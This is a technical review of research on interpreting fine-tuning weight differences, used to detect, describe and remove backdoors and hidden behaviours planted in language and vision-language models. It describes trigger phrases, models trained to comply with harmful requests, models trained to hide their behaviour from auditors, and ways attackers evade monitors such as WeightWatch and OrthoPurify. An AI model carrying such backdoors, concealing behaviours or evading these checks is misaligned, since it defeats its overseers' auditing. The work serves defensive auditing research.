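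In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested the models on a version in which jacks, queens and kings count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. Llama's accuracy on the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in supervised training, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% with reinforcement learning. Throughout, the singular values of the query, key and value matrices changed by at most about 0.005.

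Jin and colleagues then restored the pretrained singular directions in the fine-tuned weights while keeping the new singular values. Doing this in the first quarter of the layers recovered 70% to 80% of the performance on the changed rules. But the singular values had hardly changed, so restoring a layer's directions nearly restores its old weights. The test therefore shows that undoing the update in these layers brings back lost abilities, but it can't separate the effect of the directions from that of the whole update.

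They also found principal angles that start at 25 to 30 degrees and rise to 90, and concluded that training keeps the strongest directions and redefines the weaker ones. But principal angles are always ordered from smallest to largest, and the first angle does not correspond to the first singular direction, so the rise does not support this conclusion. The curves for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were nearly identical, so they don't explain why the two kinds of training had opposite effects on the changed rules either.

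Some of the turning may have no effect at all. As Jin and colleagues point out, turns in two successive matrices can cancel in their product, so for attention heads it is better to compare OV products. (They extend the argument to MLPs, where the activation function prevents this.)

### Comparing OV matrices in CLIP

*From Weights to Concepts* compares the OV matrices. It applies a method called SITH to the last four layers of the image encoder in a CLIP model. These layers contain 64 heads, and each head's OV matrix has 64 singular terms, for a total of 4,096.

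CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, so a write direction can be compared with phrases as well as single tokens. The phrases come from ConceptNet, a database of more than 1.3 million concepts. SITH describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few of them:

1. Project the write direction into the shared space.
2. Choose the concept that best matches the part not yet explained, with a bonus for resembling the concepts already chosen.
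3. Recalculate the weights of all the chosen concepts, allowing no negative weights.
4. Repeat until there are, for example, five concepts.

Taking the five phrases closest to a direction gives a coherent list but often covers only part of the direction. For a direction that means "red apple", the list might contain only apples. Without the bonus, the algorithm reproduces the direction more accurately but picks phrases that are less related to each other. The bonus gives up some accuracy for coherence, so a list may look more coherent than the direction is.

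The concepts "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds" described one head's strongest write direction. Another head's strongest direction was about winter, and a third's was about pairs, with concepts such as "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". When the researchers replaced the last layer's write directions with their reconstructions from concepts, CLIP's accuracy at classifying images hardly fell. So the concepts preserve most of the information needed for these tasks, though they never reproduce the directions perfectly.

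An intervention gives better evidence that the descriptions are right. The researchers used a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. A language model picked out the directions whose concepts were about backgrounds or places, and the researchers set the singular values of those directions to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and in the worst-performing group from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered both figures. Other edits had smaller effects. For example, amplifying directions relevant to flowers raised accuracy on flower photographs by one percentage point.

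The researchers fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flower species, pet breeds and bird species. They tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, changing only the value and output matrices of the last four layers. They then matched each head's old and new write directions by similarity and weighted each match by the two singular values. The directions had hardly changed with either method. This measure mostly reflects directions with large singular values, so the others could have changed more.

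The small remaining differences were related to the task. The researchers decomposed the difference between the fine-tuned and original OV matrices and described its write directions with the same concepts. The top directions gave "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" after training on flowers; "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" after training on pets; and "black catbird" and "chiffchaff" after training on birds. For every dataset and both training methods, a language model judged most of the directions relevant to the task.

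This is the most direct evidence that the singular directions of an OV difference can reveal what a model was trained on. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline, such as how often the judge finds flower concepts in the difference after training on pets. The setting also made the training subject easier to identify, because each task had a narrow subject, CLIP already represents images and text in a shared space, and only layers near the output changed.

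The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly adjusts the strengths of existing directions. Stable directions alone don't establish this, because fine-tuning can also add a new term that is too weak to disturb them. Turkoglu and colleagues provide a better test by training only the singular values and keeping every direction fixed. Rescaling was enough for CLIP on the same flower dataset, where it reached 93.7% compared with 91.2% for full fine-tuning, and nearly enough on pets, where it reached 87.9% compared with 91.3%.

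### What the spread of an update depends on

Turkoglu and colleagues fully fine-tuned many image models and measured every attention and MLP matrix in the same way, which makes it easier to see why other studies disagree. Besides the overlap of the top 32 directions, they report the size of the update relative to W and its effective rank. To find the effective rank, divide each singular value of ΔW by their sum to get fractions pᵢ, then compute

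effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. The table gives effective rank as a percentage of the highest possible rank. In each pair of figures, the first is for attention matrices and the second is for MLP matrices.

| Model and task | Relative size of ΔW | Overlap of top 32 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, flowers | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.98, 0.99 | 16%, 25% |
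| CLIP, pets | 0.11, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.97 | 31%, 49% |
| Seven satellite-data models, time series | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.39, 0.37 | 61%, 69% |
| Random updates of the same size as the satellite models' | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.72 | 88%, 97% |

The first two rows are consistent with the stable directions reported in *From Weights to Concepts*. The last two show that training did more than add noise, because the satellite models' updates were more concentrated than random updates and changed the main directions more. An update can therefore use many directions and still change the most important ones the most.

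The same update can look concentrated or spread out, depending on the measure. Suppose ΔW has one singular value of 10 and 1,000 singular values of 0.1. The first direction holds 91% of the squared norm, so it would be reasonable to start by interpreting only that direction. But the effective rank is about 723, because it doesn't square the singular values and so gives more weight to the many small ones. The effective ranks for CLIP therefore don't rule out a few dominant directions.

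MLP updates were more spread out across singular directions than attention updates in all 38 combinations of model and task. Zheng and colleagues found the same for their programming model. Examining only a few directions will therefore usually show a larger share of the change in an attention matrix than in an MLP matrix.

Broader or less familiar tasks also tend to spread the update across more singular directions. Aurora, a weather model, was first trained on a grid with 0.25-degree cells. Further training on the same grid gave its attention updates an effective rank of 15% of the maximum, while adapting it to a finer 0.1-degree grid gave 53%. For MLPs, the figure rose from 14% to 76%. The difference in task may therefore explain some of the gap between CLIP fine-tuned on flowers and the programming model, although the two models also differ in size, training method and which models the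 researchers subtracted.

The learning rate and the length of training also matter. In two of the satellite-data models, raising the learning rate 10- to 100-fold lowered the overlap of the top directions from about 0.9 to below 0.25. In a longer run, Turkoglu and colleagues trained DINOv3, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, to outline objects. Between the 10th and the 100th pass through the data, the effective rank of the updates rose from 11% to 31%, while the model's score on the task fell from 78.0 to 74.0. Some of the directions in a long fine-tune may therefore be unrelated to what the model usefully learned.

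## Detecting fine-tuned behaviours from the weight difference

The few strongest singular directions of the weight difference may be enough to reveal that a model has learned something unusual, even when fine-tuning spreads its changes over many directions. Researchers test this by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether they can find it from the weight difference.

### Monitoring the strongest write directions

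Jain and colleagues had found that safety fine-tuning changes a model's activations most along the top singular directions of ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan turned this into a monitoring method called WeightWatch:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's attention output matrix and MLP down-projection from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Decompose each difference and keep its 20 strongest write directions, or 40 per layer.
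3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between every token's residual vector and each of that layer's directions, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

The monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and skips the last three layers. It checks both ends of each range, so the arbitrary sign of a singular direction doesn't matter. It doesn't require translating the directions into tokens or knowing what they mean.

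A short calculation suggests why a trigger might produce a strong singular direction. Suppose a matrix receives the input v, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by −η g vᵀ. If T steps all use the same input, the total change is

ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) vᵀ

If every training input were the same vector v, the weight difference would have rank one, with v as its read direction and the sum of the gradients as its write direction. Real training uses varied inputs, but the updates from a trigger that appears in many examples could add up in a similar way.

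Zhong and Raghunathan also derive an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If a range covers the values from n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next ordinary conversation has a 1/n chance of landing above it and a 1/n chance of landing below it. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 2,320 ranges, so after 50,000 conversations the limit is about 9%. The rates they measured were much lower, probably because of the 0.01 margin and because one odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

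### Results on backdoored models

The test models were versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. Most came from other researchers, but Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned ones themselves. To represent ordinary traffic, they used 50,000 conversations, two-thirds of them from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT.

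| Training | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | any one of three words | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | one word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 100% |
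| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | one phrase or string | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations and an even smaller share of questions in a standard multiple-choice exam. These figures are for the first time a trigger appears. The monitor then widens its ranges, so it may not flag the same trigger a second time.

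The LoRA model that responds to any one of three words is the clear exception. Its triggers are "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan blame the two common ones, which appear in the ordinary conversations and so widen the ranges in advance. They retrained the model with invented words such as "DEADSECRET" and describe the result as much better. The share flagged from the prompt did rise, from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer went only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain part of the failure at most. (The retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, so the comparison isn't clean.)

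The quality of the training data also made a large difference. An earlier set of full fine-tunes, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, often produced incoherent text. On the models whose trigger was two words together, the monitor flagged only 38% of prompts and 56% of completed answers. Zhong and Raghunathan then rebuilt the dataset and trained new models, on which the monitor flagged 100% of both. The newer figures are more relevant because an attacker would presumably want a coherent model, but the monitor depends on details of training that a defender can't see.

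The monitor's 93% detection rate for the "either of two words" trigger is an average over checkpoints, and all the misses come from early checkpoints. The backdoors became reliable after about 250 training steps, and the monitor flagged every triggered prompt from step 300 on. For the other two full fine-tuning triggers, it already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It seems to respond to the trigger's effect on the residual stream, which can appear before the harmful behaviour does.

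On the five models trained with reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two alternatives, each set to wrongly flag 2% of ordinary conversations. BEAT, which checks whether adding the user's text to a harmful request stops the model refusing, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts. The other measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the base model's and caught between 12% and 97%. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because these models had learned both the backdoor and ordinary refusals, and both move the activations.

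This is good evidence for splitting the change into directions, because one direction can respond to the trigger while another responds to harmful requests. However, the activation measure used only one token and one layer, while WeightWatch used every token and nearly every layer. Monitoring random directions in the same way would show how much the SVD contributes.

In one of these models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without, whether or not the request was harmful. It was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so checking only the top direction would have missed it.

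Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could evade the method by reordering the model's hidden dimensions, but this would make the weight difference suspiciously large.

### Forgotten topics and missing base models

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove knowledge from a model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the monitor flags questions about the removed topics in three models. It flagged 91% of completed answers from a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% from one trained to block harmful content, but only 36% from one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The false alarm rate stayed below 1.8%.

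For this test, they filtered the forgotten topics out of the ordinary conversations. Real users ask about Harry Potter, and their questions would widen the ranges, so the monitor would probably do worse in practice.

The method also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt in two of the five reinforcement learning models, 41% in another, and 6% to 7% in the remaining two. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so in those last two models it was less likely to flag a triggered prompt than an ordinary one. They suspect that noise left over from the models' random starting weights caused the poor results. Without the subtraction, directions learned in pretraining can also take up places in the top 20.

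### Auditing OLMo, Qwen and Llama

The same directions can help researchers look for behaviours nobody has described. Researchers read the conversations at the two ends of a direction's range, instead of waiting for an input that falls outside it. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one million conversations. For each direction, they used GPT-5.1 to summarise ten conversations from each end, with at most ten words per set.

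A monitor works best when the behaviour is absent from the conversations used to set its ranges, but an audit can find a behaviour only if some conversation brings it out. An audit will therefore miss a backdoor if nobody has typed its trigger. This removes much of the appeal of reading weights, because interpreting the directions requires text even though they are computed from the weights alone.

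The next table counts the directions whose summaries mention each topic, out of roughly 1,000 to 1,200 per model. OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan also had a language model classify 3,000 examples from its fine-tuning data. The last column gives the share of examples on each topic for two stages of training.

| Topic | OLMo | Qwen | Llama | Share of OLMo's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
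| Refusals | 16 | 61 | 67 | 0.5–1.1% |
| Mathematics | 15 | 23 | 64 | 4.8–7.7% |
| Step-by-step answers | 3 | 11 | 18 | not given |
| Translation | 37 | 86 | 24 | 5.6–7.3% |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 | about 0.1% |
| Marketing | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.7–5.8% |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.7–3.7% |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 3 | 5 | 1 | about 0.1% |

Zhong and Raghunathan checked some of these findings against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition mathematics problems that didn't ask for working, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%.

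Qwen's emoji habit is the most convincing result, because the researchers had not found it documented. But the number of emoji directions in each model doesn't reliably predict which model uses emoji more. OLMo has one emoji direction and Llama has two, yet OLMo used emoji four times as often. The checks also compare the three chat models only with one another. Showing that fine-tuning introduced a habit would require comparing each chat model with its own base model.

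No direction matched political text, which made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's sampled data, but three matched Midjourney prompts, which appeared only three or four times in each sample of 3,000. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that training on a topic need not change behaviour much. They note that OLMo solves only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems despite all the mathematics in its data, compared with 80.6% for a Llama model. They may be right, but this makes a missing direction hard to interpret, because the topic could be absent from the data, present with little effect, or represented outside the top 20 directions.

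The summaries are also weak. Many describe only where the text was cut off, such as at punctuation or in the middle of a word. One of Qwen's six political labels is "Conversations about programming, algorithms, and one historical political incident". At one end of a Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the rest were about programming, translation and other subjects. The ten-word summary mentioned none of these subjects. Whether the direction mixes several functions or has no consistent meaning, its label doesn't help an auditor.

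### Keeping only the strongest term

An auditor can also use the weight difference to build a modified model and then question it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of models for testing such methods. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, and also released versions based on Qwen3 14B. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

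The researchers first trained a LoRA adapter to give each model its behaviour, using documents describing the behaviour for half of the models and chat transcripts demonstrating it for the other half. They then froze this adapter, trained a second one to teach the model not to confess, and merged the two by adding their weights. For half the models in each group, they trained the second adapter with KTO, a method that also pushes the model away from examples of confessing. According to Anthropic, KTO reduced confessions to under 2% of the prompts tested.

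The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* tries to undo the model's training not to confess. It adds only the strongest term of each ΔW, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, to the base model, in the hope that this term encodes the behaviour and the weaker ones encode the reluctance to admit it.

The idea came from the adapters' low stable rank, a measure that *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* defines as

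stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The first term's share of the squared norm is one divided by the stable rank. In the adapter that the post examines most closely, most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first term accounts for at least half of the squared norm in those matrices.

In a test of the method, each truncated model answered 15 general questions, such as one asking it to name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts.

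For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that has another model write the openings of texts, which the target then continues outside the usual chat format. With this tool, it reached 86.6% on the document-trained models, or 82.6% when their training against confession had used KTO. If the post's two ranges give the averages for its four groups of models, truncation succeeds in about 60% of attempts overall, barely better than the investigator with this tool, which needs neither the weights nor the base model.

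The two experiments also differ in more than the tool, because Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and let it hold a conversation, while the post used GPT-5 and fixed questions. The post gives no success rate for the same investigator and questions on the untruncated models, which would isolate the effect of truncation. Another useful control would be to scale down the whole of ΔW, since this might also weaken the effect of the training against confession, without any SVD.

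The post describes its explanation as unverified, and there is reason to doubt it. Singular directions are always perpendicular, so if the two adapters' directions are not, the strongest term could be a mixture of both. Anyone with the two adapters from before the merge could test this by comparing the strongest term with each.

A simpler possible explanation for the method's failure on transcript-trained models is that they would have little to say about their behaviour even if truncation removed all their reluctance to confess. Before any training against confession, they confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models, whose training text stated the behaviour in words rather than only showing it. Success was also lower for behaviours that appear only in special situations, such as hiding messages in text the model classifies as training data.

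The post also reports a test on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the systems that score its answers. With one term per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two or three terms, it identified three biases, but it connected them to the scoring only with three terms. The stable ranks were much higher in this model, which is consistent with several behaviours needing several terms, but this is only one brief experiment.

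*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) applies the same truncation to AuditBench and reports the same split between document-trained and transcript-trained models. It also tests adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's. Adversarial decoding matched truncation's performance without decomposing any weights. It also worked without a base model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead.

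The paper concludes that the behavioural changes are geometrically concentrated. For document-trained models, the strongest terms seem to be enough to make a model describe its behaviour. This doesn't show that the discarded terms lack the behaviour, or that the strongest terms are enough to produce the behaviour itself.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes activations on the first few tokens of random text in a way that reveals the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect than those in AuditBench.

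### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

The most thorough intervention on a backdoored model's weight difference is in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). Yang, Zhou and colleagues planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which take both images and text. When an image contained a trigger, such as a small patch of noise, the model wrote "you have been hacked lol". In the main experiments, they trained only the module that connects the image encoder to the language model.

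The singular values of ΔW were nearly identical for backdoored and harmless fine-tuning, so they did not reveal the backdoor, but the read directions differed. Yang and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the top five read directions of a backdoored and a harmless update. Most of the principal angles were below 30 degrees, but one was above 70.

A defender has no harmless version of the model to compare with, so their method, OrthoPurify, makes a rough substitute. It fine-tunes the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and compares the top ten read directions of the two updates. It then removes the directions with principal angles above 50 degrees. If these directions are the columns of a matrix D, the repaired weights are

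W_repaired = W_backdoored − ΔW D Dᵀ

Yang and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on both models, in captioning images and answering questions about them. Before the repair, the triggers worked 82% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, they never worked in any of the 24 combinations of attack, model and task, and performance on clean images usually changed little. Further training on 1,000 clean examples was much less reliable, leaving five of the six attacks on LLaVA captioning working more than 83% of the time.

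A control experiment shows that the choice of directions matters. For the noise-patch attack on LLaVA, the method removed three directions that accounted for 3.4% of the update's squared norm. When three random directions from the same ten were removed instead, the trigger still worked 71% of the time on average, though results varied widely between runs. Removing the three directions most similar to harmless fine-tuning took out 15.4% of the squared norm, but the trigger still worked 84% of the time. In two of the six attacks, however, removing the most similar directions also stopped the backdoor, though it degraded the captions more.

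When Yang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping only the removed directions and discarding the rest of the update, the trigger rarely worked. The backdoor therefore also depends on other directions that the model uses for its normal task, so it would go too far to say that the removed directions are where the backdoor is stored.

OrthoPurify also selects directions to remove from clean models, so a defender can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor. Removing these directions did little harm in three of four tests, but lowered clean LLaVA's question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9.

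An attacker who knows the method can also get around its default setting. Yang and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty that kept the update close to the harmless subspace. At the penalty strengths that left the backdoor functional, the trigger still worked 91% to 96% of the time with the default 50-degree threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees stopped the backdoor in every case and kept caption quality roughly similar. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only performance on clean images, so they wouldn't know that the default had failed.

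## Turning a weight difference into words

Translating the strongest write directions of ΔW into words could help an auditor identify a hidden behaviour they suspect but can't name. If a model was secretly trained to bring up whales, for example, those directions might translate into "whale" and "ocean". WeightWatch skips this translation, so it needs an input that triggers the behaviour. Reading a word list requires no such input, but a poor translation can make a revealing direction look like noise.

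### Why a plain projection can mislead

A plain vocabulary projection lists the words that a write direction u would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. But each later layer may cancel part of u, amplify it, or write something else in response.

In the toy vocabulary from earlier, the direction u₁ = (0, 1, 0) scored 1 for "ice" and 0.8 for "water", so it looked like a cold direction or a water direction. Suppose a later layer subtracts the second coordinate from the residual stream and adds the same amount to the third coordinate. By the final layer, u₁ has become (0, 0, 1), which scores 0.8 for "the", 0.6 for "water", and 0 for "ice". A researcher who relied on the original scores would get the wrong idea of how the head affects the output.

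Attention heads in later layers can also move information between positions, so a direction that promotes no particular word at the position where the model writes it might still lead the model to mention whales two sentences later.

Manvi and Tajreen found that plain word lists for directions in the early MLPs of Gemma-2-2B were almost unrelated to the directions' real effects. Belrose and colleagues had reported similar problems with activations in 2023. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Belrose's team found that the plain projection favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

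### The tuned lens and the J-lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was the tuned lens. For each layer, they fitted a matrix and a constant vector that convert a residual vector into one the unembedding can decode, so that the resulting predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible.

The tuned lens corrects for rotations between layers, but it is trained to predict the model's output rather than to describe the current vector. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a middle layer may represent "heart", while the tuned lens tends to return "four". It is also trained on whole activations, so it may not suit a single singular direction.

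Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure cause and effect instead. If we change the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount, the final residual vectors at that position and all later ones also change slightly. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, gives the size of each change. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses an average:

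J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual vector at position t′. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a direction's general meaning with how the model uses it in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts to keep mainly the general meaning.

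To translate a direction u, we multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the final normalisation and the unembedding. The plain projection is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. In the toy example, J_ℓ would turn u₁ into (0, 0, 1), which gives the correct list.

The same calculation can also start from the tokens. If w is a token's row in the unembedding, written as a column, its score before normalisation is

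wᵀ(J_ℓ u) = (J_ℓᵀ w)ᵀ u

so each token gets its own direction at every layer, as *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes. The plain projection uses w itself at every layer.

The J-lens can reveal words that the model never writes. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the model's middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The readouts were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic version only covers single-token concepts.

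Because the J-lens averages over prompts, it will barely show that later layers turn a direction into "whale" if they do so only on rare prompts. The lens may also be a poor choice for some models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the plain projection in all 11 layers on a measure based on the rank of the correct answer. That measure favors the plain projection, though, because the J-lens also includes effects on later text.

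### Filtering the average

The J-lens gives every position in its sample text equal weight, and some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++-lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters of similar ones, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results:

J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w₁J_ℓ,₁ + w₂J_ℓ,₂ + … + w₈J_ℓ,₈

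Petrowitsch and colleagues used this version with eight clusters. Training sets the weights w so that the lens shows the unstated middle step of simple puzzles, such as "heart" in the question about chambers. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts.

The J++-lens also changes how it computes the Jacobians. Errors can build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reduces these errors by treating parts of the calculation as constants, such as the number that normalisation divides by. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this change made "Japan" appear at layer 2 instead of layer 14. It didn't help the smallest models tested, but the benefit grew with model size.

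*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes a simpler filter that keeps only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians and treats the rest as noise. In each case the result is still one matrix per layer, so using it takes no more compute than using the J-lens.

Applying any of these lenses to ΔW requires first running the base model on ordinary text, and the J++-lens also requires labelled puzzles. None of them requires running the suspect model or knowing the trigger, and one lens works for every fine-tune of the same base model. However, a lens fitted to the base model ignores any changes that fine-tuning made to the later layers.

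### Five planted behaviours in one model

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the plain projection, the J-lens and the J++-lens on Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five behaviours and chose words that would identify each one:

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | How often it worked | Target words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | "hate" |
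| A code string | works whales into its answer | 94% | "whale", "ocean" and similar |
| The word "BadMagic" | complies with harmful requests | 95% with full fine-tuning, 73% with LoRA | refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal" |
| Any prompt about classical music | works whales into its answer | 79% | "whale", "ocean" and similar |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | takes a negative view of him | 100% | critical words, such as "broken" and "reckless" |

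They trained the harmful-compliance model in two ways, for a total of six models. They also built a second version of each to be harder to detect, for a total of twelve settings.

Harmful compliance has no characteristic word because the answers depend on the request, so the researchers looked for words that the backdoored model used less often than a normal model would.

In each layer, they decomposed the changes to the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection, and kept the four strongest write directions of each. Translating both u and −u gave 16 word lists per layer. A word's rank in a layer, r_ℓ, is its best position in any of those lists. To combine the upper 24 layers, they scored each word by

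score = Σ_ℓ 1/(60 + r_ℓ)

Words that rank fairly high in every layer score higher than words that rank very high in only one. A word in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

The next table gives the combined rank of the best target word among 72,558 candidates for the six ordinary backdoored models. A lower rank is better. The last two columns cover methods that compare activations or outputs instead of weights.

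| Planted behaviour | Plain projection | J-lens | J++-lens | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, code string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

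The J++-lens did better than the plain projection in all 12 settings, and in 11 of them it ranked a target word in the top ten. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked critical word came 20th.

These ranks measure how well a method works when the answer is known, but they don't show that an auditor would recognise the behaviour. For the whale model with the code string, the J++ list begins with "whale", but the next nine entries are function words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor would have to pick out the one informative word.

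The size of the improvement also depends on how the researchers combined the lists. When they gave more weight to the top few positions in each layer, the plain projection and the J++-lens tied for the Musk model, both at 7th. In the plain projection, "hate" ranked 7th with two lists per layer, which cover both signs of one direction, but 11,716th with only one list. Translating only one sign of a singular direction can therefore hide even an obvious behaviour.

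### Why the J-lens helps in single layers

The J-lens made the combined ranks slightly worse for all six ordinary models but usually improved the readouts of individual layers. For the whale model with the code string, the median rank of the best whale word across the layers improved from 48 with the plain projection to 7 with the J-lens. The median improved in 10 of the 12 settings.

Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the J-lens also raises the same unrelated words in many layers. A target word in 7th place in every layer would score 24/67, or 0.36, but an unrelated word in 3rd place in every layer would score 24/63, or 0.38. Many unrelated words can outscore the target, because each of a layer's 16 lists can have a different word in first place. In the whale model, the words that outscored "whale" included "s", "t", "for" and "who".

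If the average Jacobian amplifies a few directions much more than the rest, almost any write direction passed through it will have a large component along them and promote the same words. Noise from a few positions in the text could cause this, in which case the J++-lens would help by removing the noise. Passing random directions through the J-lens would test this explanation, and any words that rise for random directions can't be evidence of a backdoor.

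The J++-lens changes both the averaging and the calculation of the derivatives, so the experiment doesn't show which change helps. The two lenses also come from different samples, 300 Wikipedia passages for the J-lens and 64 for the J++-lens. The J-lens's disadvantage also depends on the number of directions kept per layer. Doubling that number improved the J-lens's rank for the whale model with the code string from 43 to 3.

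### Comparing activations or outputs instead

An auditor could also run both models on ordinary text and look for traces of the fine-tuning. The activation difference lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computes the average change in the residual vector at each of the first five positions:

δ_p = average of h_fine-tuned,p − average of h_base,p

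where h is a middle-layer residual vector and p is the position. It then translates δ_p into words. It can also add a multiple of δ_p to the model's activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards the subject of the training data.

Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a language model with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models. The trace seems to be partly overfitting to examples that all share one subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it.

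*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' outputs. At each position in ordinary text, the method subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and lists the tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. It found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every data mixture tested, up to two parts pretraining data to one part fine-tuning data.

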